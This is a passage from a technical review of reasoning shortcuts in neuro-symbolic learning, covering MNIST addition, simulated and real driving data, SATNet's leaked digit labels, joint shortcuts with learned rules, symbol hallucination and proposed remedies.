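Random guessing would identify about 10% of the digits correctly. A score of 0.1% is so far below this that the network must be telling the digits apart to some extent and consistently giving them the wrong names. The score is also lower than it would be if training chose among the six readings at random, since one network in six would then read the even digits correctly. In this task, training seems to have favoured the shortcuts over the intended reading.

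The two studies agree on concept scores but not on label scores, which differ by 32 points for Logic Tensor Networks. Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a new implementation of these networks, which may account for some of the gap. A network with a label F1 of 66% has not learned a shortcut in the strict sense, because it does not fit the labels. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the two 2023 results with label scores above 98% and concept scores below 1%.

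The two studies also seem to have found different kinds of mistake. Bortolotti and colleagues measured a collapse of 0.61 for DeepProbLog, and in their published confusion matrix, the network used only about half of the digits. An exact swap of even and odd digits would have used all ten.

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the best label predictions on a separate validation set, which they describe as common practice. Choosing settings this way cannot favour correct concepts over a shortcut that predicts the labels equally well.

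The rule also affected how well the networks learned the concepts. Marconato and colleagues built a smaller data set with only three kinds of digit pair. Networks trained on the sums of the digits had a concept F1 of 0% in all three designs. Networks trained on the products reached label scores of 98% to 100% and concept scores of 38% to 78%, though two of the designs still never recognised one of the digits.

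### Wrong concepts on later tasks

Marconato and colleagues studied continual learning, where a system learns several tasks in sequence. They tested what happens when the system learns concepts wrongly on one task and needs them again for a later one. Training on a new task can also cause forgetting by overwriting what the network learned earlier. A failure on a later test can come from a shortcut or from forgetting, so the experiments need a comparison between tasks with and without shortcuts.

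The task without shortcuts divides MNIST addition into nine stages, each with two of the possible sums. The task with shortcuts has two stages, the first with the four even sums above and the second with all sums of two odd digits. The odd digits are easy to identify, since 1 + 1 = 2 determines which images are 1s and 9 + 9 = 18 determines which are 9s, but nothing in the second stage corrects mistakes about the even digits.

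Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on both sequences without concept labels. To limit forgetting, they stored some earlier examples with the network's outputs for them and reused these in later training. The network got 81.3% of the concepts right after nine stages without shortcuts, but 19.6% after two stages with shortcuts. The second figure varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points.

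They then tested the networks trained on even and odd digits with 4,000 new pairs, such as an even digit next to an odd one. Seven training strategies that used only the labels all scored below 13% on these sums. Forgetting contributed, because the networks also did badly on the two original tasks, where the best strategy got 62.2% of the sums right. But a network that remembered the first stage perfectly could still fail. If it reads 4 as 9 and 8 as 3, it still gets 4 + 8 = 12 right, but if it also reads 9 correctly, it calculates 4 + 9 as 18.

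A second data set, CLE4EVR, contains images of two three-dimensional objects, labelled by whether the objects have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. It extends the example with grey, red, green and blue objects to five tasks, each with two new colours and two new shapes. An object detector cuts out the two objects, and one network processes both.

These labels constrain the names very little. Within a task, the network only has to give the two colours different names, which it can do in 10 × 9 = 90 ways. Over five tasks, there are $90^5$, or about 5.9 billion, ways to name the colours, and the same number for the shapes. Most namings that give all ten colours different names would do no harm, because the network could still tell whether two objects matched.

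The final test used 300 images that combined objects from different tasks, such as a red cube and a pink diamond. The two objects always differed in both colour and shape, so the correct answer was always "neither". Without concept supervision, DeepProbLog was right only about 25% of the time. A harmless renaming cannot explain this, so the network must have merged colours or shapes from different tasks. If it reused the same two colour names and the same two shape names throughout, both names would differ for about a quarter of these pairs, which is close to the observed score. Some errors may also come from the object detector, because Marconato and colleagues counted an image as wrong if the detector found fewer than two objects.

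### Shapes and simulated traffic

Bortolotti and colleagues designed rsbench, the collection of tasks they published with countrss, as a benchmark for comparing systems under the same conditions. The effects of a shortcut usually appear only on data that differ from the training data, so rsbench provides such test data or lets users generate them for everything except the real driving images.

Bortolotti and colleagues use three tasks in their main comparison. The first is MNIST-EvenOdd, which uses digits. The second is inspired by Wassily Kandinsky's paintings. Each example has three small pictures, each containing three figures, and each figure is a square, triangle or circle in red, blue or yellow. The label states whether the pictures share a pattern, such as each having exactly two figures of the same colour. The third task uses driving scenes from SDD-OIA, the synthetic substitute for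 the BDD-OIA dashcam data, with 6,820 training images.

| Task | Design | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky | DeepProbLog | 87% | 25% | 0.69 |
| Kandinsky | Logic Tensor Networks | 77% | 35% | 0.00 |
| Simulated driving | DeepProbLog | 80% | 49% | 0.86 |
| Simulated driving | Logic Tensor Networks | 82% | 46% | 0.81 |

These figures are averages over ten runs. On the Kandinsky task, the two designs learned similarly poor concepts but differed greatly in collapse. DeepProbLog used only some of the combinations of shape and colour, while Logic Tensor Networks used all of them but mostly attached them to the wrong figures. Someone who looked only at collapse would conclude that Logic Tensor Networks had no problem.

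Bortolotti and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks without rules, including one built on CLIP, which was pretrained on images and captions. On the Kandinsky task, the CLIP version had a label F1 of 99% and a concept F1 of 32%. This suggests that a strong pretrained model does not prevent shortcuts by itself, but the evidence is indirect because these networks have no concept outputs. The researchers had to estimate the concepts from the networks' internal activity, and they warn that their method can underestimate what a network has learned.

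Some low concept scores in rsbench probably reflect unsuccessful training. In one task, the system sees eight digits and must decide whether two equations hold, one with sums and one with products. Over five runs, DeepProbLog got 80% of the answers right but 11% of the digits, which is about what guessing would give. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that a network could solve this task by reading every digit as 4. But that reading always makes both equations true, so the network would be wrong whenever an equation is false.

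### The ambulance test

The simulated traffic scenes made it possible to test the ambulance example from the first section. The rule added in that example, as Marconato and colleagues state it in their overview, lets the vehicle proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. The danger depends on which shortcut the extractor has learned. The next table compares a shortcut that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" with one that activates "red light" for both and never activates "pedestrian".

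| What is on the road | Correct action in an emergency | Concepts exchanged | "Red light" covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | go | stop | go |
| Pedestrian only | stop | go | go |
| Red light and pedestrian | stop | stop | go |
| Neither | go | go | go |

Under the new rule, both extractors lead to the wrong action in two of the four scenes. The first causes one dangerous mistake and one needless stop. With the second, the car drives at the pedestrian in both scenes that contain one.

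Bortolotti and colleagues trained neuro-symbolic systems on SDD-OIA under the normal traffic rules, then added emergency rules for stopping and turning and scored their action predictions on new scenes. Label F1 fell from 80% to 62% for DeepProbLog and from 82% to 72% for Logic Tensor Networks.

The drop agrees with the prediction that wrong concepts will fail under new rules. But an F1 score for actions does not distinguish between a needless stop and a collision, and Bortolotti and colleagues did not report how often the vehicle drove at pedestrians. The comparison also lacks a system with correct concepts, and the emergency scenes may have been harder in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from shortcuts. An ordinary network's score fell furthest, from 93% to 47%, but the network has no written rules to replace, so its result is weak evidence about its concepts.

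### Real driving images

The main evidence from real images comes from BDD-OIA, which contains 16,082 dashcam images for training. A system has to decide whether moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right are each possible. Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog because it alone, of the designs they considered, guarantees that its answers obey the rules. For comparison, they trained a second extractor on the concept annotations, froze it, and applied the same rules to its output. The table gives averages over ten runs.

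| Training | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Concept annotations only | 64.8% | 60.3% |

Without annotations, the network learned much worse concepts but chose better actions. Under the idealised assumptions of the proofs, perfect concepts would produce perfect labels, but real extractors make mistakes. Label supervision, unlike training only on the annotations, pushes a network towards mistakes that leave the action unchanged.

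The confusion matrices show a pattern typical of shortcuts. For some actions, DeepProbLog predicted one combination of concepts that justified the action, and it predicted that same combination for every scene, whatever the true combination was.

Still, these results are weaker evidence of shortcuts than the digit experiments. A true shortcut would fit the labels much better than an F1 of 71.4%. The concept scores also depend on imperfect annotations. In many images where a left turn was possible, the annotators had marked the concepts needed to justify it as absent. Even the extractor trained directly on the annotations reached only 60.3%, so much of the error must come from difficult images or poor annotations. Missing concept supervision accounts for the other 21 points.

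### Tasks built to contain shortcuts

In much of this work, researchers found shortcuts because they chose tasks that have them. Marconato and colleagues chose the even-digit sums so that several readings would fit, and Bortolotti and colleagues selected tasks for rsbench because shortcuts provably affect them. Failure rates on such tasks measure how often networks take a shortcut when one exists, but not how common such tasks are.

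A task can have many shortcuts that training never finds. The coin experiment by Manhaeve and colleagues illustrates this on a small scale, since about a quarter of the successful runs found the intended solution. In the XOR and even-odd experiments, successful runs almost never found it. These failures do not come from a general inability to learn concepts from labels, because DeepProbLog learned the digits without help on tasks without shortcuts, where the data included nearly every sum and one network read both digits.

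BDD-OIA is better evidence against the objection than any artificial task. It dates from 2020, before researchers had a name for reasoning shortcuts, and its rules are ordinary traffic rules. Its ambiguity comes from driving itself, since drivers have many reasons to stop, rather than from the experiment. But it is a single research data set with noisy annotations. None of these studies examined a deployed system or a representative sample of practical tasks, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often shortcuts occur in use.

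### Correct symbols and new rules

These experiments test whether wrong concepts damage performance on new tasks. Correct concepts are enough for a new task in a system with fixed rules, as long as someone supplies the new rules and the inference layer applies them exactly. This is why DeepProbLog could add three-digit numbers after it had learned to read single digits. Correct concepts may not be enough if the system has to learn part of the reasoning.

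Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, studied systems of this second kind. Their networks take pictures of logic puzzles as input and must find a solution that satisfies a set of constraints. Compared with the training puzzles, the test puzzles either contain new objects, use new kinds of constraint, or require longer or different chains of reasoning.

They developed an extension of Logic Tensor Networks, called iLTN, that learns to solve a puzzle in steps. It starts with a probability for each possible entry in the solution. At every step it measures how well these probabilities satisfy the constraints, adjusts them, and pushes them closer to a definite answer. It can take more steps for harder puzzles. Shahid and Rothe compared three versions:

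- a network that learns to go from picture to solution without this stepwise procedure, which they call "grounding-only"
- a version of iLTN that receives the correct symbols and learns only the reasoning
- the full iLTN, which learns to recognise the symbols and to reason at the same time

The grounding-only network did well on puzzles like those in training but much worse on all three kinds of new puzzle. The full iLTN was far more robust, and in several cases it compared favourably with the version given the correct symbols. Shahid and Rothe conclude that a system can have the right symbols and still be unable to use them in new combinations, so reasoning needs its own training objective. In the abstract of their symposium paper with the same title, they go further and call the evidence "conclusive" that grounding is necessary but insufficient.

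The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. According to the extended abstract by Shahid and Rothe, the grounding-only network was trained end to end, from picture to solution. This kind of label supervision often leaves concepts wrong, and the abstract reports no concept accuracy for this network. The network may have failed on new puzzles because it could not reason, or because it had learned the wrong meanings for its symbols and a reasoning shortcut had hidden the error during training.

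A cleaner test would give the correct symbols to two systems, one with the stepwise procedure and one without it. If only the first could handle new puzzles, grounding could not explain the difference. The version of iLTN that received correct symbols includes the stepwise procedure, so it covers only half of this comparison. The results are therefore good evidence that learning to reason in steps helps, but weaker evidence about how a correctly grounded system would perform without the stepwise procedure.

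## Systems that learn the rules as well as the symbols

When a programmer writes the rules, any reading of the digits that gives wrong sums lowers the system's accuracy. A system that learns its own rules can avoid this loss by adjusting them to fit the wrong reading. SATNet, the best-known early attempt to learn rules and symbols together, failed in a simpler way.

### SATNet and the leaked digits

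*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network layer that learns logical constraints from examples. The layer builds on MAXSAT, a standard logic problem in which the goal is to assign true or false to variables so that they satisfy as many clauses as possible, such as "A or not B". An ordinary solver receives the clauses and searches for the values, whereas SATNet also learns the clauses. It stores them as a table of numbers that record which variables each clause contains and whether each one is negated.

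Training makes small adjustments, which are impossible for a variable that can only be true or false. SATNet therefore replaces each variable with an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions. An arrow along a fixed "truth direction" means true, the opposite arrow means false, and an arrow at right angles to both means a probability of one half. The layer holds the arrows of the known variables fixed and turns the others one at a time until no turn improves the fit with the clauses. The result depends smoothly on the table and the inputs, so training can use an error in the answer to correct both the clauses and a network that supplies the inputs.

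A Sudoku grid has 81 cells with nine possible digits each, which makes 729 variables such as "the top-left cell is a 4". After training on 9,000 puzzles written as symbols, SATNet solved 98.3% of new ones without being given the rules. In visual Sudoku, the filled cells are MNIST images and a network has to read them first. SATNet's designers originally reported that it solved 63.2% of new visual puzzles. They put the best possible score at 74.8%, because their digit reader was 99.2% accurate, a puzzle has 36.2 filled cells on average, and $0.992^{36.2} \approx 0.748$.

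In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023, first presented in 2020), Chang, Flokas and colleagues traced this success to digit labels that had leaked into training. The training target for each puzzle was the whole completed grid, including the cells that were filled from the start. This is harmless when the puzzle consists of symbols, because SATNet returns the given cells unchanged and they always match the target. With images, SATNet returns the network's reading of each given digit, and comparing that reading with the true digit trains the network directly as a digit classifier. The system was therefore getting concept supervision, about 36 digit labels per puzzle.

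When Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss, accuracy on visual Sudoku fell to 0% on both training and new puzzles, and the network read digits no better than chance. Accuracy on symbolic puzzles stayed at 97.6%. Even with the leaked labels, 8 of 10 runs solved no puzzles, and accuracy on new puzzles averaged 11.9% over all ten runs. In the two successful runs, the system solved no puzzles until the network had learned to read digits, and the layer began to learn Sudoku only after that.

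SATNet got every training puzzle wrong, so it did not take a reasoning shortcut as Marconato and colleagues define the term, although they list it among the early examples. The labels gave enough information to identify the digits, because if a row has one image and eight labelled blanks, the rules of Sudoku leave only one digit that the image can show. Training failed, probably because the network needed rules to correct its readings of the images, but the layer could not learn those rules without meaningful readings.

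Chang and colleagues also devised a much easier test. A network sees one digit and activates one of ten symbols, and SATNet must learn which symbol goes with which of ten labels. Some configurations did no better than chance, although careful tuning brought accuracy to 99%. The symbols need no particular meaning. If the network uses its third symbol for 8s, SATNet can learn to translate that symbol into the label 8. All $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways of matching symbols to digits work equally well, so passing the test shows only that the system can distinguish the ten digits.

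### Recovering the digits without labels

In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) divided the work into stages and recovered most of the lost performance using data that labelled only the blank cells.

First, a network called InfoGAN sorted the images into nine groups by appearance, without labels, and a smaller network learned to reproduce the grouping. The group numbers were arbitrary, so group 3 might contain the 8s. SATNet could still learn the rules with this numbering, because renaming the digits consistently doesn't change the rules of Sudoku.

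Topan and colleagues found the right names by comparing the cells where the system predicted "group 3", for example, with the cells labelled 1, 2 and so on. Their loss function rewarded a close match with any one digit, and the best matches gave the renaming. The system got only 22% of cells right at this stage, about twice the rate of guessing, but this was enough to work out the names. The researchers then applied the renaming and trained both parts together in the usual way.

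The method solved 62.8% of the puzzles, or 64.8% with an extra correcting layer. In the same study, SATNet solved 66.5% with leaked labels and 0% without them. Topan and colleagues also found that a small programming error and the way the code returned the given cells had caused much of the instability between runs. The 8 failures in 10 are therefore weaker evidence about SATNet's design than the 0%, which remained after the corrections.

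The method needs groups that are at least about 88% accurate, and 4 of 10 InfoGAN runs fell short. The 64.8% figure seems to cover only runs with good groups, since Topan and colleagues report a grouping accuracy of 95.6% for the runs behind it, with little variation. He and Li assume in their theory that the network already sorts the images correctly and only has to name the groups. Topan and colleagues in effect had to achieve that sorting in practice. Handwritten digits suit this approach because each digit has its own typical shape.

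### Wrong concepts with wrong rules

A system that fits its labels can still have learned both the symbols and the rules wrongly. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call this a joint reasoning shortcut. In their example, a system is given two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. The training data contain pairs of two even digits, two odd digits, and an odd digit followed by an even one, but no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one.

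Suppose the network outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, and the system learns to subtract the second symbol from the first.

| Pair | Example | Odd sum? | Symbols | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | 4, 2 | no (0) | 0, 0 | 0 |
| odd, odd | 3, 5 | no (0) | 1, 1 | 0 |
| odd, even | 3, 4 | yes (1) | 1, 0 | 1 |
| even, odd (not in training) | 4, 3 | yes (1) | 0, 1 | −1 |

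The system gets every training label right but fails on every missing pair because it has learned the wrong rule. If a programmer had fixed the correct rule, the same two symbols would have given 0 + 1 = 1 for the missing pair, which is the right label. A system could also read all ten digits perfectly and still learn that a sum is odd only when an odd digit comes first and an even one second. That rule also fits the training data and fails on the same missing pairs.

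### Which differences are harmless

Nobody has named the symbols in such a system, so a solution can differ from the intended one and still give the right answers. Suppose the network reads 4s as 7 and 7s as 4, but the learned rules treat "7" as four and "4" as seven. The two changes cancel, and the system gives the same answers as the intended solution for every pair, including pairs it has never seen. Bortolotti and colleagues count a solution as correct if it differs from the intended one only in renamed values or reordered concepts, and the rules undo those differences. A joint shortcut is any other solution that fits the labels perfectly.

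A system that swaps its symbols for pedestrians and red lights has a shortcut if its rules are fixed. If it learns its rules, the swap only changes the order of the symbols, and becomes dangerous only if someone later gives the two symbols the wrong names. Marconato and colleagues write that every ordinary shortcut is also a joint one, but the swap is an exception under this definition. An extractor that uses one symbol for both pedestrians and red lights does have a joint shortcut, because no renaming can separate them.

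### Why the possibilities multiply

With learned rules, the count runs over pairs of a remapping $\alpha$ and an inference layer $\beta$, and the condition for fitting the labels becomes

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)$$

Subtracting the harmless renamings from the number of deterministic pairs that meet this condition leaves the joint shortcuts.

The odd-sum task is small enough to count by hand if it uses only the digits 0 to 3, a shared extractor, and training data with all 16 pairs. The learned rule is then a table with 16 yes-or-no entries. To fit this data, the extractor must give even and odd digits different symbols. If 0 and 1 shared a symbol, the rule would receive the same input for (0, 0) and (0, 1), which need different labels. The extractor can still use one symbol for both 0 and 2, and another for both 1 and 3.

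- If it merges nothing, there are 24 ways to hand out the four symbols, and the data then determine all 16 entries of the table. These 24 solutions are all harmless renamings.
- If it merges one pair of digits, there are 48 ways to hand out three symbols. The data determine 9 entries and leave 7 free, so each way goes with $2^7 = 128$ tables, which makes 6,144 solutions.
- If it merges both pairs, there are 12 ways to hand out two symbols. Only 4 entries matter and 12 are free, which makes $12 \times 2^{12} = 49{,}152$ solutions.

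The total is 55,296 joint shortcuts. With the correct rule fixed, the same task has 31 shortcuts.

Bortolotti and colleagues extended countrss to make such counts. Their figures also let the two digits trade places, which doubles the number of solutions.

| Digits in the task | Shortcuts with fixed rules | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
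| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 6 | 2,980 | 445 billion | 17,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

(Most of these are estimates. The paper describes its four-digit case as the range from 0 to 4, but the count by hand matches 0 to 3.)

The third column exaggerates the problem because most of its growth comes from table entries for symbols that the extractor never outputs, and changing those entries changes no prediction. The last column gives a better comparison because it counts tables that differ only in those entries as one. By that measure, learning the rules doubles the number of shortcuts for four digits and multiplies it by 16 for eight.

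The theorem for fixed rules extends to this setting with a slightly weaker conclusion. Suppose a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, the earlier assumptions about the data hold, and the inference layer satisfies extremality. Then every system that reaches the maximum likelihood has learned the right concepts and rules, up to a harmless renaming.

Ordinary MNIST addition with a shared extractor meets the main condition because, as with fixed rules, each digit added to itself gives a different sum. Every digit therefore needs its own symbol, and the training pairs then fill the whole table. This argument fails in the odd-sum task because every digit added to itself gives an even number.

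### What trained systems learn

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several systems on both tasks, with every digit pair in the data and a shared extractor. DeepProbLog received the correct rules, and the others had to learn them. One of these was a concept bottleneck network, which predicts concepts and then computes the label from those alone. Such networks usually train on annotated concepts, but this one had no annotations. Deep Symbolic Learning learns its rules as a truth table using fuzzy logic, and a variant does the same with probabilities. A self-explaining network learned to reconstruct the images in addition to learning the rules.

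The researchers scored the concepts after matching the learned symbols to the true digits as well as possible. They scored the rules by feeding the true digits, renamed using the same matching, into the learned inference layer. The table gives averages over five runs.

| System | Addition: concept F1 | Addition: rule F1 | Odd sum: label F1 | Odd sum: concept F1 | Odd sum: collapse | Odd sum: rule F1 |
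|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rules given) | 99% | – | 99% | 43% | 0.36 | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 99% | 100% | 90% | 9% | 0.66 | 54% |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 98% | 100% | 94% | 7% | 0.80 | 52% |
| Probabilistic variant | 92% | 90% | 99% | 7% | 0.80 | 50% |
| Self-explaining network | 80% | 75% | 99% | 49% | 0.01 | 53% |

Two of the systems learned both the digits and the addition rule almost perfectly from the sums alone, as the theorem allows. None of the systems learned the digits on the odd-sum task.

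The scores of Deep Symbolic Learning and its variant are what we would expect if the network distinguished only even digits from odd ones. A collapse of 0.80 means the network used two of the ten symbols. Each would then be matched to one correct digit but also assigned to four others, so the two matched digits would each have an F1 score of one third and the other eight would have 0. The average would be 6.7%, close to the observed 7%.

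The rule scores are harder to interpret. They are about 50%, the same as guessing, but a system with two symbols uses only 4 of the 100 entries in its table, so its score depends mostly on the 96 entries that training never used. The score does not show that the system learned a wrong rule for the symbols it used, and the label scores of 94% and 99% suggest that it did not.

A third task used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with three classes defined by logical formulas. The concept bottleneck and the probabilistic variant again scored 99% on labels, but they scored 19% and 22% on concepts and 1% each on rules. Bortolotti and colleagues tested these rules on 100 random combinations of shapes, colours, materials and sizes, so the rules probably failed partly because training did not cover some of the combinations.

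### Correct concepts, wrong rules

Bortolotti and colleagues trained the concept bottleneck with two kinds of extra supervision on the version of the odd-sum task that leaves out one kind of pair. Concept supervision gave the true digit for every image. Rule supervision fed pairs of true digits directly into the inference layer and gave the correct label for each pair.

| Extra supervision | Label F1 on pairs like those in training | Label F1 on the missing kind |
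|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% |
| Rules only | 99% | 1% |
| Concepts only | 97% | 40% |
| Concepts and rules | 97% | 97% |

The learned rule is a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of digits. The training pairs cover 75 of them. The other 25, for an even digit followed by an odd one, do not affect any training label, so $2^{25}$, or about 33.5 million, tables fit the data equally well. For these pairs, a system that recognizes both digits correctly will find the right entry, but training has not determined its value. In a system with fixed rules, the programmer has already filled in these entries.

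The 1% score in the table's second row is puzzling. Whether a sum is odd does not depend on the order of the digits, so a system with a shared extractor that had learned the correct rule would treat (4, 3) exactly like (3, 4). The system therefore did not learn the rule it was shown from rule supervision alone. The same supervision worked when the network also had the right digits, at least as judged by the labels.

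Annotating only some concepts may not remove the shortcut. In one version of this experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues annotated two of the ten digits, and the network still used only two symbols and had a concept score of 7%. The annotated digits were probably 3 and 4, the first two in their listed order for adding annotations. If so, a network that labels every odd digit "3" and every even digit "4" would match all of those annotations.

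### Naming the symbols after training

Learned symbols start without names, so a researcher can train the system first and then use a set of annotated images to work out what each symbol stands for. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two lists, finds the one-to-one matching between symbols and true values that agrees best with the annotations. If the network labels every 4 as "8" and every 8 as "4", the matching swaps them back. Applying the same matching to the rows and columns of the rule table makes the rules readable too. This worked for the concept bottleneck on MNIST addition, whose 99% concept score was measured after the matching.

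The method works only if the system has learned the intended concepts, though possibly under different names. It fails when several concepts collapse into one symbol. If one symbol covers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, a one-to-one matching can name it after only one of those digits, and the name will be wrong for the other four. The symbol means "odd", which no digit's name expresses, and no later step can recover from the symbol which odd digit the image showed.

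A system can also avoid collapse and still learn the wrong symbols. The self-explaining network used all ten symbols on the odd-sum task, yet only 53% of its digits were right after the best possible matching. Its symbols must each have covered parts of several digits. A poor score after matching therefore indicates that the system has learned something other than renamed digits.

Topan and colleagues could name their groups without annotated images because Sudoku labels are themselves digits. In most tasks, the labels differ from the concepts, so an answer such as "odd" or "stop" can't be used to name any symbol.

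### Symbol hallucinations

Using a large pretrained model can avoid the need to learn the symbols at all. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of system on five tasks in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. In one, a network learned its symbols from the final answers, using neuro-symbolic training methods such as Scallop. In the other, a prompted model such as GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash read the symbols from the input and passed them to a program. The trained systems were 11 to 31 percentage points more accurate on three tasks, and the prompted systems were 15 and 39 points more accurate on the other two.

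Stein and colleagues then checked whether better symbols explained the cases that Scallop got right and the system with Gemini got wrong. Scallop's symbols were correct in only 14% of these cases for questions about CLEVR scenes, 16% for identifying plants from their leaves, and none for working out family relationships from short texts. They use the term "symbol hallucination" for cases where the network outputs symbols that do not appear to be in the input but that lead the program to the right answer.

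In one text about a family, Gemini extracted the correct facts, but the program could not derive the answer from them. Scallop reported a false fact, "Benjamin is the son of Timothy", and reached the correct answer. In the leaf task, the program identifies a plant by the edge, shape and texture of its leaf. For one leaf, Scallop reported a finely toothed edge and Gemini a smooth one, and it was unclear from the picture which was right. Human judges disagreed with Scallop on 59% of edges and 60% of shapes in such cases, but they also often disagreed with one another, and their agreement on texture was barely above chance.

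Stein and colleagues examined only cases where the prompted system had failed, so the percentages do not measure how often Scallop is wrong overall. When the program gives a wrong answer from correct symbols, a system with correct symbols always fails, so Scallop can succeed only with wrong ones. Selecting such cases makes the trained system's symbols look worse than they are on average.

Symbol hallucination overlaps with reasoning shortcuts but covers more. In a shortcut, the correct symbols would also have given the correct answer. Stein and colleagues also use the term "symbol hallucination" for cases where the program is faulty and only wrong symbols lead to the right answer, as with the driving rules that left out stop signs.

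Stein and colleagues document symbol hallucination in Scallop and propose prompting as a cure. A prompted model was not trained on the program's answers, so a faulty program cannot distort how the model interprets the input, and the fault shows up as a wrong answer. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a pretrained model could bring the problem back. Marconato and colleagues describe symbol hallucination as a fault of language models prompted to produce both the symbols and the program, but Stein and colleagues do not report this.

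The models in this comparison are from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the accuracy gaps are out of date. Even within that generation, the gap between them and the trained systems narrowed as the models grew larger. Stein and colleagues saw the choice of symbols and program as the main remaining problem. A model that makes this choice itself could combine wrong symbols with wrong rules. Marconato and colleagues consider it an open question whether pretrained models are subject to joint shortcuts in the strict sense.

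## Trials of methods that correct the symbols

Most neuro-symbolic systems still train their own extractor instead of prompting a pretrained model. If the rules are known, an engineer can remove shortcuts by adding to the rules, the data or the training objective, or by restricting the network. Researchers have proposed about ten such remedies, and some that remove nearly every shortcut in theory fail in training.

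The toy task with two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, shows the best that several of these methods can do. As counted earlier, 60 assignments of digits fit these sums, and only one is correct.

| Added to the two sums | Assignments that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Reconstruction of the images | 36 |
| Whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Reconstruction and the comparison | 9 |
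| Annotations for every 4 | 6 |
| The product | 4 |
| The product and the comparison | 1 |
| Annotations for every 4 and every 3 | 1 |

### More tasks and more rules

A network that trains on several tasks at once must predict every task's label correctly from the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that training this way is equivalent to training on one task that combines all their rules, so adding a task can remove shortcuts but never create them.

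Suppose the system must also predict whether the first digit is larger than the second. For the 4 and the 5 the answer is no, so the network must read the 4 as the smaller of two numbers that add up to 9, which can be any digit from 0 to 4. For the 3 and the 2 the answer is yes, so it must read the 3 as the larger of two numbers that add up to 5, which can be 3, 4 or 5. This leaves 5 × 3 = 15 assignments, the correct one and 14 shortcuts. One of the shortcuts reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1.

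Predicting the product as well as the sum removes more wrong assignments, because only 4 and 5 add up to 9 and multiply to 20, and only 2 and 3 add up to 5 and multiply to 6. But neither operation depends on the order of the digits, so the network can still exchange 4 and 5, exchange 2 and 3, or do both. That leaves four assignments, including the correct one. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues wrongly states that only the correct assignment predicts both the sum and the product. Adding the comparison leaves only the correct one, because either exchange would reverse its answer.

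In the 2023 trial with three kinds of digit pair, neither sums nor products alone had produced reliable concepts, but networks that learned both reached a concept F1 of 98% to 99.8% in all three designs. Swapping the two digits in a pair changes neither their sum nor their product, but this probably caused no trouble because some digits occurred in more than one pair. If a 4 appears with a 5 in one example and with a 3 in another, the sums and products allow it to be 4 or 5 in the first and 3 or 4 in the second, so it must be 4.

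This method requires collecting a second set of labels, for a task that treats the confused concepts differently. In the driving example, the ambulance's emergency rule would be such a task. A car that must also learn to stop only for pedestrians in an emergency can no longer swap pedestrians and red lights. The number of readings that fit falls from 27 to 4, and the three remaining shortcuts are wrong only about whether the light is red when there is also a pedestrian.

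An engineer can also add a rule without adding a task. The overview suggests a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. If the extractor swaps pedestrians and red lights, it will break this rule when a pedestrian is in the road and the light is green, because it will report both a red and a green light. Adding the rule requires expert knowledge but no labels. In the simplified driving task, however, the decision does not depend on green lights, so the network can satisfy the rule by never reporting one and still swap pedestrians and red lights. Another rule that the car needs a green light to go would help, but an unrestricted network could still fail to report the green light whenever a pedestrian is present. Marconato and colleagues list no trial of this remedy and point out that it cannot help with MNIST addition, where any extra constraint would change what addition means.

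Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode the rules and constraints in a single matrix that works with gradient-based training. They conclude that how a system connects its rules to its network is critical for avoiding shortcuts. Such choices can affect which solution training reaches, but a wrong reading that satisfies every rule and constraint still fits as well as the right one.

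### Annotating the concepts

Concept supervision penalizes the network for every annotated concept it gets wrong. In the toy task, annotating every 4 also determines the 5s, since the two must add up to 9, but it leaves the six possible readings of 3 and 2. Annotating every 3 as well leaves only one possible reading.

A shared extractor needs fewer annotations, because what it learns about a 4 in one pair of digits applies to all other pairs. An unrestricted network can fit the annotated combinations of concepts and misread the rest, so in the worst case someone has to annotate every combination. The 21 yes-or-no concepts of BDD-OIA have about 2.1 million combinations. Using the model's uncertainty to choose what to annotate can reduce the work.

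### Keeping different inputs apart

Three remedies need no annotations and discourage the network from merging concepts. The first is reconstruction, described earlier, in which a second network redraws the image from the concepts and a description of its style. At best it rules out the 24 toy assignments that merge digits. It also makes the model larger and harder to train.

The proof behind reconstruction assumes that the style description contains no information about which digit the image shows. If this assumption fails, the second network can redraw the digit from the style alone, and the penalty does not constrain the concepts.

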